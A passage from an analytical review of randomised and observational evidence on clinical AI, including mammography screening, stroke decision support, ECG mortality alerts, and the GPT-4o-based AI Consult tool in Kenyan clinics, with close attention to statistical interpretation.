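For some of those women, a later screening would find the cancer, and earlier treatment might have helped. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning that their cancer would never have harmed them. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, argues that the extra cancers in MASAI suggest real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is reasonable evidence, but a slow invasive cancer that would never have harmed an older woman is also likely to be small and confined to the breast. The next screening round would help to settle this, because if AI mostly found cancers early, radiologists should find fewer in the AI group in that round.

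Nobody knows yet whether the AI changes the number of women who die of breast cancer. The trial followed women for two years, and deaths from cancers found at screening usually come much later. There were also only 175 interval cancers in the whole trial, so a difference in deaths would be very hard to detect.

MASAI used version 1.7 of the Transpara software, which has since been updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on stored Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, against 87.1% for the older one. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. A clinic that installs the new version would therefore send more of the cancers that screening can find to two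 radiologists, but this study gives no reason to expect fewer missed cancers.

### Stroke care in 77 Chinese hospitals

GOLDEN BRIDGE II found the clearest effect on an outcome that patients feel directly. It was a cluster-randomised trial of decision support for ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked artery. The trial randomly assigned 38 hospitals to the system and 39 to usual care. Between January 2021 and June 2023, the hospitals enrolled 21,603 patients who had arrived within seven days of their first symptoms. The software analysed each patient's brain scan, classified the likely cause of the stroke and recommended treatment, mainly to prevent another one.

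*Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports new strokes, heart attacks and deaths from vascular disease. Within three months, 2.9% of patients in the AI hospitals had one of these events, against 3.9% in the others, or about one event prevented for every 95 patients treated with the system. The adjusted hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which events occur over time, was 0.74 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.93). At 12 months the rates were 4.0% and 5.5%, or one event prevented for every 68 patients. Bleeding, the main danger of drugs that prevent clots, did not differ significantly.

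Deaths and disability did not differ either. This is about what one would expect, although a physician who rated the paper for a McMaster University evidence service found it slightly anomalous. Most of a patient's disability comes from the first stroke, which had already happened when the software read the scan. Preventing a second event in one patient out of 95 can change the share of disabled patients by only about a percentage point, and probably less.

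The result for deaths has changed between reports. NeuroNews' *AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality* (2025) covered a conference talk in which the investigators reported significantly fewer deaths from any cause at 12 months (3.0% against 3.5%, hazard ratio 0.77). The published paper reports no significant difference. The conference analysis may have ignored the grouping of patients by hospital. Patients in the same hospital tend to resemble one another, so a correct analysis of a cluster trial gives a wider interval than one that treats them as independent. If patients had been randomised individually, the three-month result would have an interval of about 0.64 to 0.86, compared with the published 0.58 to 0.93. The conference P values are close to what an analysis that ignored hospitals would give. NeuroNews does not describe the method, so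 this is an inference from the arithmetic, but it is a good reason to prefer the paper.

It is harder to attribute the effect to the software alone. Doctors in the AI hospitals also received training in the system, according to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher. Staff knew which group they were in. The American Heart Association's *GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (2024), a summary of the first results, calls the intervention "multifaceted". The trial therefore estimates the effect of the whole package, and a hospital that bought only the software might see a smaller effect.

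The size of the effect is a little puzzling, given how little the measured care differed. Hospitals with the system delivered 91.4% of the recommended steps, against 89.8% elsewhere. Each patient was due about 7.6 steps, so the difference comes to about 12 extra steps and about one fewer event per 100 patients. If the benefit came only through these steps, every dozen of them would have prevented a stroke, a heart attack or a death, which seems too many. More likely, the system also improved things that the score does not count, such as the choice of drug for a particular cause of stroke, or the hospitals differed in some other way. The investigators mention differences in care patterns and in outpatient treatment. A company, Beijing Ande Yizhi Technology, was among the funders.

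Several of the McMaster raters also doubted that the result would apply in other countries. One pointed out that decision support should help most where doctors follow guidelines least consistently, but the control hospitals were already doing nine out of ten steps by the trial's own score.

### Warnings about patients who may die

The cardiologist Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, had just reviewed all 88 published randomised trials of medical AI, none of which aimed mainly to reduce deaths, when a trial with that aim appeared in April 2024. That trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024), tested software that reads an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and estimates the patient's risk of dying. When the risk was high, the patient's doctor received a report and a warning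 message. The trial included 15,965 patients and 39 doctors.

Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, against 4.3% in the control group (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% interval 0.70 to 0.99). The difference of 0.7 percentage points means one death prevented for about every 143 patients in the alert group, with a rough interval of 77 to 1,000 patients. The trial is fairly good evidence that the alerts saved some lives, but the number saved is very uncertain.

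The reduction in deaths occurred mainly among the patients an alert should help, those whose ECG looked dangerous (hazard ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.90). The software flagged about a tenth of the patients. If the whole benefit came through them, the warning saved the lives of about 7 in every 100 flagged patients. That is a very large effect for an alert, and Lin and colleagues say that exactly how it worked is still unknown, though they found that flagged patients in the alert group received more intensive care.

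Among flagged patients, deaths from heart disease fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, a hazard ratio of 0.07, which should be read with caution. Few treatments work that well, and the number of deaths must be small, perhaps 19 against 2. This fall also explains only about 2 of the 7 fewer deaths per 100 patients, so the rest of the benefit must have come from other causes of death. This is possible, since the ECG score also predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis in the control group, so the message may have worked as a general warning that a patient was very ill. Thirteen authors may profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system adopt the software.

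The same technology has led to quicker treatment and more diagnoses in other trials. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a review, describes a Taiwanese trial of 43,234 patients in which an ECG alert for heart attacks cut the typical time from arriving in the emergency department to reopening the artery from 96 minutes to 82. In an American trial with 22,641 adults, doctors who got an alert about a weakly pumping heart diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients, against 1.6% with usual care. Both changes could plausibly improve patients' health, but these results don't show whether they did.

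There is little randomised evidence on sepsis and deterioration alerts, which hospitals have adopted widely. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, searched up to the end of May 2026 for studies of AI that doctors were using on live patients. They found nine, six of them randomised. Only one of the six, the Taiwanese ECG trial, had death as its main outcome. Four of the nine studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those four were not randomised.

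The best randomised sepsis result in the review comes from 598 patients in one American emergency department. The software flagged possible sepsis and automatically notified a pharmacist. Patients got antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and over the following 28 days they spent 24.1 days alive and out of hospital instead of 22.5, a difference patients would value. A trial of this size in a single department cannot show whether the same thing would happen elsewhere, and the pharmacist may have mattered as much as the prediction.

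An American trial of decision support for pneumonia found a larger effect. Among 6,848 patients, the odds of dying within 30 days were 38% lower with the system, and more patients went straight home. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) rates the trial at high risk of bias, so flaws in how the researchers ran it could have produced some of the difference.

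### A good prediction that doctors rarely opened

In PRIMA-AI, a trial at the Charité hospital in Berlin, the process linking predictions to patient benefit failed at an early step. Kidney transplants often fail eventually, and patients then have to choose between kinds of dialysis, another transplant and palliative care. Doctors are supposed to discuss these options with patients in good time. Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, added a model to the hospital's record system that estimated each patient's risk of losing the transplant within a year. They hoped a high score would prompt this discussion.

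The researchers randomly assigned 76 patients whose transplants were already working poorly. Over 12 months, 14 of 36 patients (39%) in the AI group and 16 of 40 (40%) in the control group recalled such a conversation. Shared decision-making, patients' distress and their relationship with their doctor did not differ between the groups either. The model's predictions for these patients were excellent, with an area under the curve of 0.92.

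The doctors mostly did not look at the scores. One said they had used the tool at every visit, and the others estimated their use at 0% to 30%. The score was in a separate tab, one click away, and no alert appeared when it was high. Several doctors said they lacked the time or saw no need for it. Osmanodja and colleagues had decided against alerts, partly because doctors who thought the score irrelevant would find them a nuisance.

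The researchers had also expected only 10% to 15% of control patients to have the conversation, but 40% did, probably because everyone in the trial was already close to needing it. This left less room for improvement. Because the trial had so few patients, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 23 percentage points in the share who had the conversation to a rise of 21 points. A useful effect is still possible, but the low use makes one unlikely.

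The same trial shows how small trials can mislead in the other direction, by suggesting a large benefit. Three patients in the AI group lost their transplant, compared with seven in the control group. Ten events are too few to show that the software halved transplant failure (P = 0.32), and the software is unlikely to have caused the difference because doctors hardly opened it.

An American trial among cancer patients suggests that the missing element was a message to the doctor. It also used a model to prompt conversations about what seriously ill patients wanted, but its predictions triggered such a message. Among 20,506 patients, the share with a documented conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. The two trials also differed in other ways. Doctors in the American trial started from a very low rate of conversations, and its researchers counted notes instead of asking patients.

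Alerting staff does not guarantee an improvement either. In Denmark, software that listened to emergency calls recognised 85% of cardiac arrests, but its alerts did not significantly increase the share that call handlers recognised (93.7% with alerts and 90.5% without), because the call handlers often disregarded them.

### Forty positive trials out of 54

Ceccarelli and colleagues, who describe those last two trials, reviewed 54 randomised trials of AI in health care and classed 40 of them (74.1%) as positive. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026), also published in October 2026, reviewed ten studies of AI in family practice and similar clinics. Only two were trials that measured outcomes important to patients, and neither showed a benefit. The two reviews can both be right, although they seem to disagree.

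Much of the difference lies in what each counts as a clinical outcome. Ceccarelli and colleagues count diagnostic accuracy. Their positive trials include software that helped doctors find more bowel growths during colonoscopy, an app that helped young people with diabetes count carbohydrates, and a program that taught surgical skills better than a remote instructor. These benefits could all be worthwhile, but few of the trials show that patients lived longer or stayed out of hospital.

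Two trials appear in both reviews. One is the American trial of alerts about a weakly pumping heart, which counted new diagnoses. The other tested software that summarised the records of 184 children with asthma. Ceccarelli and colleagues call its results mixed, because the software cut the time doctors took to review a record from 11.3 minutes to 3.5 but did not clearly reduce asthma attacks. Jain and colleagues point out that the times were not measured but estimated in a survey that 28 of 42 clinicians answered. The trial was also far too small to show or rule out a benefit to the children, of whom 12% in the AI group and 15% in the other group had an attack (odds ratio 0.82, interval 0.37 to 1.96).

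Apart from the asthma trial, Jain and colleagues found only one trial that measured outcomes important to patients. It covered 724 adults with muscle and joint pain, and software gave their physiotherapists recommendations based on similar past patients. About 55% of patients in each group felt better after 12 weeks. On a scale of everyday function, 59.7% of the AI group improved by an important amount, against 70.3% with usual care. The difference was smaller than the 15% that the trial's researchers had said would matter. Physiotherapists had used the tool mostly to confirm what they already did. Jain and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low. None of the ten studies they reviewed tested a large language model, but the Kenyan trial of AI Consult set out to do so.

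Most of the 54 trials were also weak. Only 16 had a low risk of bias, and in 12 the comparison group got nothing or stayed on a waiting list, which makes almost any intervention look better. The trials ranged from 20 participants to 288,832 clinical interactions, and some followed people for only two weeks. Conversational software, such as chatbots for depression or smoking, had the best record, with positive results in 19 of 22 trials, but many of these were small and relied on participants' own reports.

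Counting trials gives all of these equal weight. It also handles non-inferiority trials badly. An American trial found that an AI coach helped people at risk of diabetes as much as a human coach did (31.7% and 31.9% reached the goal). The trial achieved its researchers' aim, but Ceccarelli and colleagues count it as neutral. They also define "positive" inconsistently. In one place it means a statistically significant improvement in the main outcome, and in another it also depends on the size of the effect and the authors' own interpretation. Their subtotals for each kind of AI do not quite add up to 40.

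*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 heart trials, of which 22 (71%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, usually a process measure. Counting trials this way hides large differences in their size. One of the other nine, a British trial of AI stethoscopes, included 1.55 million of the review's 1.69 million patients (92%). It found no significant increase in new diagnoses of heart failure (ratio 0.94, interval 0.86 to 1.02), although many of its patients were probably never examined with the stethoscope.

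Ong and colleagues could pool some results, which gives large trials more weight. In the pooled results, decision support that reads images reduced major cardiovascular events by about a quarter (risk ratio 0.74, interval 0.58 to 0.96). This is so close to the GOLDEN BRIDGE II result that the two are probably not independent evidence. The certainty of the evidence was low or very low for all the pooled results.

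A fairer comparison puts each trial's effect on the same scale and shows its uncertainty. The intervals below are rough calculations from the published rates, except the one for GOLDEN BRIDGE II, which its investigators reported.

| Trial | People | Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Difference per 1,000 people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 105,934 | Interval cancer within two years | 0.155% | 0.176% | 0.2 fewer (0.7 fewer to 0.3 more) |
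| GOLDEN BRIDGE II | 21,603 | New vascular event within three months | 2.9% | 3.9% | 10 fewer (4 to 20 fewer) |
| ECG alerts, Taiwan | 15,965 | Death within 90 days | 3.6% | 4.3% | 7 fewer (1 to 13 fewer) |
| Childhood asthma | 184 | Asthma attack | 12% | 15% | 30 fewer (130 fewer to 70 more) |
| PRIMA-AI | 76 | Conversation about treatment | 39% | 40% | 11 fewer (230 fewer to 210 more) |

Publication bias makes the count look even better, because researchers and companies are more likely to publish trials with positive results, and journals are more likely to want them. Neither Ong and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues could test for this bias, because too few trials measured the same thing. In the census of American devices, about two thirds of those with a registered trial had no peer-reviewed publication, which gives some idea of how large the bias could be.

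Selective publication of significant results also exaggerates the effects in published trials. Suppose a system truly lowers the death rate from 4.0% to 3.6%, and many hospitals each test it with 1,000 patients per group. A trial of that size would show a statistically significant benefit only if it observed a reduction of at least about 1.7 percentage points, four times the true reduction. Every hospital that reported a success would therefore greatly overestimate the benefit, even if it reported its results honestly.

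The Taiwanese ECG trial may have a mild case of this problem. With about 8,000 patients in each group, the difference had to be about 0.6 points to reach significance, and the trial observed 0.7. A repeat of the trial would most likely find a smaller benefit.

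## One tool studied two ways: AI Consult in Kenya

AI Consult is a decision-support tool that uses a large language model to check clinicians' work. Two studies tested nearly the same version of it in the same Kenyan clinics in the first half of 2025. In the first, doctors read notes from patients' visits and found fewer errors when the clinician had the tool. The second was a randomised trial that measured patients' health, their satisfaction and some of the costs, and patients did not clearly do better with the tool.

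### A checker inside the medical record

Penda Health, a private company, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that receive about 400,000 visits a year. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor's approval.

In February 2024, Penda introduced an early version of AI Consult that gave advice only when officers pressed a button. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that officers' use of it rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, and that some skipped it when they felt sure of the case. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 visits in which officers had asked for advice. In 62% of these visits, the officer changed nothing in the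 notes afterwards. The advice was potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), and officers adopted it at least partly in 67 of those, although follow-up reviews found no patient who came to harm.

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with an automatic check. When an officer moves on from a field in the record, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the medicines, the record system sends the visit's data, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model made by OpenAI. The accompanying instructions include summaries of Kenyan guidelines and examples of good and bad care. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that the officer can open or leave. Red shows a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer can still ignore the advice.

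Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, described a typical success in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. She then got a yellow alert that his heart rate was high, with advice to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

### The first study: errors in the notes

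*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the launch of the automatic version. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. In the end, 57 officers had it and 49 did not. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups of 20,589 and 18,990 add up to 39,579.

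OpenAI recruited 108 doctors, 29 of them in Kenya, to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits. The doctors did not know which officers had the tool, or that the study was about AI. They saw only the written record, which included the patient's history, test results, diagnosis and treatment plan. They scored each part from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The error rates below are calculated from the published relative reductions and numbers needed to treat.

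| Kind of error | Visits with an error, without the tool | With the tool | Relative fall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14, which are large effects for a single piece of software. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, which is a reason for caution, but blinding the raters gives some protection against bias.

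The raters' agreement on whether a visit contained an error was only fair, at 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement usually makes a real difference look smaller, so it is unlikely to have produced the difference between visits with and without the tool. A more serious problem is that the raters judged care from notes that the tool had helped to write. By the end of the study, typical notes were 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. An officer who asked the right questions but didn't write down the answers would have scored badly, and the tool prompts officers to write things down. Donabedian raised the same concern about rating the record instead of the care. Fuller notes could help explain why errors fell most in history-taking, which depends most on what the officer types. They are less likely to explain the fall in wrong medicines,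 because the prescription in the record is normally what the patient got.

Two of OpenAI's own models, GPT-4.1 and o3, also rated the notes, and their ratings showed larger falls in treatment errors, of 22% and 19%. Korom and colleagues suggest these larger figures may be less reliable because officers with the tool had already revised their notes in response to a language model's feedback.

A study can avoid this problem by having someone other than the note-writer assess the patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) designed such a study, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after a language model commented. Clinic doctors then assessed the plans from before and after the comments without knowing which was which, and the researchers also used laboratory tests.

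The Kenyan result also depended on changes Penda made after the first month. In that month, officers with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as officers who could not see the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, sent officers their own figures and rank, and had respected colleagues coach the others. The share fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it. Treatment errors had fallen by only 4% in the first month (interval from a 3% rise to an 11% fall), compared with 13% afterwards. Because Penda made these changes at about the same time, their separate effects are unknown. A clinic that only installed the software might get the smaller effect.

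One patient in each group died after a visit in which the software had raised red alerts. The patient in the group without the tool was a young adult with chest pain, and the officer could not see the alerts. The patient in the group with the tool was an infant with low oxygen. Nobody knows whether the officer saw the infant's alerts, because red alerts did not appear reliably in the first month.

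Penda staff phoned patients eight days after the visit, and fewer than 40% answered. Among those who did, 3.8% of the group with the tool and 4.3% of the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The raters found a treatment error in about half of all visits, yet about 96% of the patients who answered said they felt better, which is hard to explain unless most of the errors made little difference within a week.

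### The trial: treatment failure within 14 days

The trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. Its sponsor, the global health nonprofit PATH, had set out the aims a month earlier in *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025). The main aim was to find out whether the tool reduced the number of patients who returned with unresolved problems or needed emergency care.

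*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics, 52 with the tool and 51 without. Each patient belonged to the group of the officer who saw them, so this was a cluster-randomised trial. The officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients by 16 July, and the main analysis included 9,347 of them.

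Treatment failure meant that within 14 days the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two Kenyan family doctors from a panel of six then reviewed each reported event. The patients, the research assistants and the panel did not know which group each patient was in.

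The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda cloud credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues state that OpenAI had no part in the trial. Korom and Kiptinness, who led the first study and co-authored the trial, hold stock options in Penda.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients whose officers had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose officers did not (2.0%). These raw figures are very slightly worse for the tool, with an odds ratio of 1.08, but the trial's main result is an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours it. Because failures were rare, this means about 23% fewer failures, or five fewer per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

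### How the raw and adjusted figures can disagree

The adjusted figure comes from a model in which each clinic and each officer has a separate underlying failure rate, so it mostly compares officers with and without the tool who worked in the same clinic. This matters because the two groups' patients were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without. At Pipeline, the figures were 90 and 585.

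If treatment fails more often at some clinics than others, perhaps because their patients are sicker or find it easier to come back, an uneven split can reverse the raw result. The example below uses real patient counts from two clinics but invented failure rates. In it, the tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic.

| Clinic | Patients without the tool | Patients with the tool | Failure rate without | Failure rate with |
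|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 401 | 1,088 | 4% | 3% |
| Pipeline | 585 | 90 | 1% | 0.75% |
| Both together | 986 | 1,178 | 2.2% | 2.8% |

The tool helps at both clinics, but the combined failure rate is higher with it because most of the patients treated with it were at the clinic where treatment fails more often. This is Simpson's paradox.

The claim that this happened in the trial is an inference, and readers cannot check it because the trial's publications do not give each clinic's failure rate. Busy officers may also have contributed, since a few officers with many patients and many failures can dominate the raw total, while the model gives each of them less weight.

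When the groups are this unbalanced, the adjusted figure is the better guide, but it is still fragile. It rests on only 196 failures, and the researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the other. Those 32 extra missing patients could matter when the groups differ by 8 failures. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them, so the 14 are not independent results.

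NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%. Both are accurate, but the choice of figure changes a reader's impression of the trial.

### How many patients it would have taken

The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Few interventions in primary care do that much good. Detecting five fewer failures per 1,000, a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, would take about 10,800 patients per group by the standard sample-size formula, before allowing for clustering. The researchers had assumed that clustering would multiply the number needed by 1.5, which raises it to about 16,200 per group. They analysed about 4,670. The trial would probably have missed a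 real benefit of this size, so a null result is weak evidence against one.

Bilal Mateen of PATH, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. That is much larger than the 32,400 the formula gives, probably because his figure is for hospital admissions and deaths, which happened to 17 patients without the tool and 14 with it. Detecting a 25% fall in events that rare would take about 120,000 patients in total, even without clustering.

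### Better notes, similar care

The trial's panel also reviewed the notes of 2,000 visits, and the results agreed with the first study. Officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), an appropriate treatment plan (1.71) and a comprehensive note (1.68). These odds ratios can suggest a larger difference than there is. If 60% of notes without the tool were rated good, an odds ratio of 1.7 would mean about 72% were with it.

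The researchers also counted specific things that officers did for high blood pressure, diabetes, malnutrition and infections. PATH had chosen these conditions because they are common but often go untreated or misdiagnosed.

| What officers did | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed antibiotics to patients with a fever of 38 °C or more | 79% | 76% |
| Treated those patients correctly, including by withholding antibiotics | 46% | 42% |
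| Newly diagnosed high blood pressure in adults | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Started treatment after that diagnosis | 23.5% | 17.4% |
| Diagnosed acute malnutrition in assessed children under five | 36% | 38% |
| Referred eligible children to a nutritionist | 29% | 34% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and some of the groups are small. For correct antibiotic treatment, the data are compatible with odds anywhere from half to one and a half times those without AI Consult. Still, if the treatment plans improved as much as the panel's ratings suggest, we would expect to see an improvement somewhere in this table. Most likely, part of the improvement was in how the plans were written.

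The panel looked separately at 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's decision was unjustified in 71.6% of cases, so in at least 52.1% the officer made an unjustified decision without fully following the advice.

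### Satisfaction and cost

Patient satisfaction was similar in the two groups. Among 826 patients interviewed on the day of their visit, the median score was 4.0 out of 5 in both groups, and the odds of high satisfaction were nearly identical (odds ratio 1.02, interval 0.70 to 1.49). Nearly everyone (95%) said the consultation was the right length.

This is unsurprising because patients never saw the tool, so it could affect their satisfaction only through the officer's behaviour. Most patients also already gave ratings of 4 or 5, which left little room for improvement. A clinician interviewed by Obong’o and colleagues had credited the 2024 version with raising Penda's patient ratings, which did rise by about three points that year. But there was no comparison group then, and the trial gives no reason to think the software caused the rise.

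In the trial, GPT-4o cost an average of $0.04 per patient. Spending on antibiotics was $3.71 per patient with the tool and $3.85 without it, an adjusted difference of $0.15 (interval $0.04 to $0.25). Agweyu and colleagues call this a positive signal because the saving is larger than the cost of running the model.

The lower spending on antibiotics is weak evidence that the tool saves money. The researchers decided after the trial to analyse spending, looked at several categories of medicine, and did not correct for the number of comparisons. Most other categories showed no difference. What would have caused the saving is also unclear. Officers gave antibiotics to about the same share of patients with fever, so they may have chosen cheaper ones, but nobody has shown that they did.

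The $0.04 covers only the model's usage fees, not the cost of building the tool into the record system, monitoring its advice, or providing the kind of coaching that Penda needed in the first study. The demonstration copy that Penda offers to outside researchers gives some idea of these other costs. It costs $700 to set up and up to $500 a month to host. If the saving is real, it comes to $0.11 per patient after the model's fees, or about $44,000 a year across Penda's 400,000 visits, which has to cover all the other costs.

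Officers' extra time could easily cost more than that. In the first study, the typical visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without. Over 400,000 visits, the difference would add up to about 22,800 hours a year, and the saving would cover less than two dollars an hour. The trial found a typical consultation time of 11 minutes in both groups, which would spare Penda this expense, but the two studies probably measured time differently.

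The saving may not go to Penda. Penda pays for the software, while patients and their insurers pay for the medicines, so lower spending on antibiotics could reduce Penda's revenue.

### Why patients did no better

Agweyu and colleagues offer several explanations for the null result, and the data from Penda make it possible to test most of them.

The estimate is imprecise because the trial was planned for a very large effect. The trial paper attributes the imprecision to a lower failure rate than expected, but the plan assumed 2% without the tool, and the trial found 2.0%.

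They also suggest that Penda's standards were already high, leaving little room for improvement. Penda trains and audits its officers more than most clinics in Kenya. But in the safety audit, doctors found safety concerns in 37% of the notes that officers wrote before seeing any advice, and in the trial only 46% of patients with a high fever got correct antibiotic treatment without the tool. Care could have improved a lot, but there was much less room to improve 14-day outcomes, since 98% of patients already avoided treatment failure.

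That supports a different explanation. Alastair Denniston, another co-author, told the University of Birmingham that many conditions in primary care clear up without much treatment, so better clinical reasoning may change outcomes only slightly. This is probably the most important reason, and it also explains how the raters in the first study could find so many errors among patients who mostly recovered.

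Officers' uneven use of the advice is also a good explanation. The trial added no incentives to follow it, whereas in the first study coaching roughly halved the share of visits with an unresolved red alert. A trial of the software with coaching might therefore find a larger effect, but like the Chinese stroke trial, it would be testing a package rather than the software alone.

The 14-day limit must have hidden some benefits. If Njeri had sent the boy with the heart defect home, he might well have seemed fine two weeks later, and the trial would have counted no failure. But we can't tell from one case how often this happens. Most long-term benefit in adults would come from finding and treating conditions like high blood pressure, and officers with the tool did not find more cases of high blood pressure.

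Agweyu and colleagues mention that officers in the same clinic may have shared what they learned from the tool. Earlier exposure seems at least as likely to have narrowed the gap. The trial started days after the first study, at almost the same clinics and with a similar number of officers, so some officers in the group without the tool had probably just spent eleven weeks using it. All of Penda's officers had also had access to the 2024 version. Korom and colleagues found that officers with the tool learned to avoid mistakes: the share of visits whose first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%. If the lessons lasted, the trial compared officers who had the tool with officers who had already learned from it. (Whether clinicians lose skills by relying on such tools is a separate question.)

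The definition of failure may also have biased the results against the tool. Korom and colleagues found that officers who had it were less likely to omit advice to the patient and a follow-up plan. Patients are more likely to return if an officer tells them to come back should their symptoms persist, and the trial counted a return as a failure. The same study found that patients who got inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%, against 12.3% of those who got only appropriate ones), perhaps because they had wanted those medicines. Careful prescribing could therefore send some patients to another clinic.

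Finally, the model is out of date. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes the first study's model as GPT-4o from August 2024. The trial's paper lists its model's release date as May 2025, although the trial began in April. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with much stronger models, and AI Consult's design lets Penda switch to one easily.

A stronger model would probably give better advice. In the first study, raters found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where AI Consult's last check of the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where its last check of the treatment was green, so GPT-4o seems to have missed many errors. But most of the advice in red alerts was already good, and officers often did not follow it. A stronger model might also have little effect on illnesses that clear up on their own. Finding out would take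 another trial, and the last trial's results appeared 11 months after it enrolled its final patient.

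## Comparing hospitals before and after adoption

Hospitals introduce most clinical AI without randomizing who gets it, so researchers have to use hospital records to judge whether it helped. Early-warning systems are a good test of how much those records can show, because hospitals have used them for years, they are meant to prevent deaths, and researchers have evaluated them with several designs, some much better than others at showing whether the system caused a change in outcomes.

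### Alerts that call the team

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a risk score built into Epic's record system. Epic also makes the sepsis model that did badly in Michigan. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. When a patient reaches the highest risk category, it notifies the rapid-response team, critical care staff who come to patients on ordinary wards.

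Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a 2026 study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 RWJBarnabas hospitals. The share of these patients who died in hospital fell from 23.1% before the hospitals adopted the tool to 18.6% afterward, or about one fewer death for every 22 patients.

Part of this fall came from a change in the patients. The odds of death were 24% lower after adoption, but 18% lower once the researchers adjusted for patients' risk. Starting from a death rate of 23.1%, the adjusted figure would give a rate of about 19.8%, a fall of 3.3 points. The adjustment covers only recorded differences between patients.

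Staff called the rapid-response team in 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, without a significant rise in transfers to intensive care. If the whole benefit came from those extra calls, one in every three or four would have saved a life, which seems too many. More likely, the teams also reached other patients sooner, or something else that changed at the same time saved lives.

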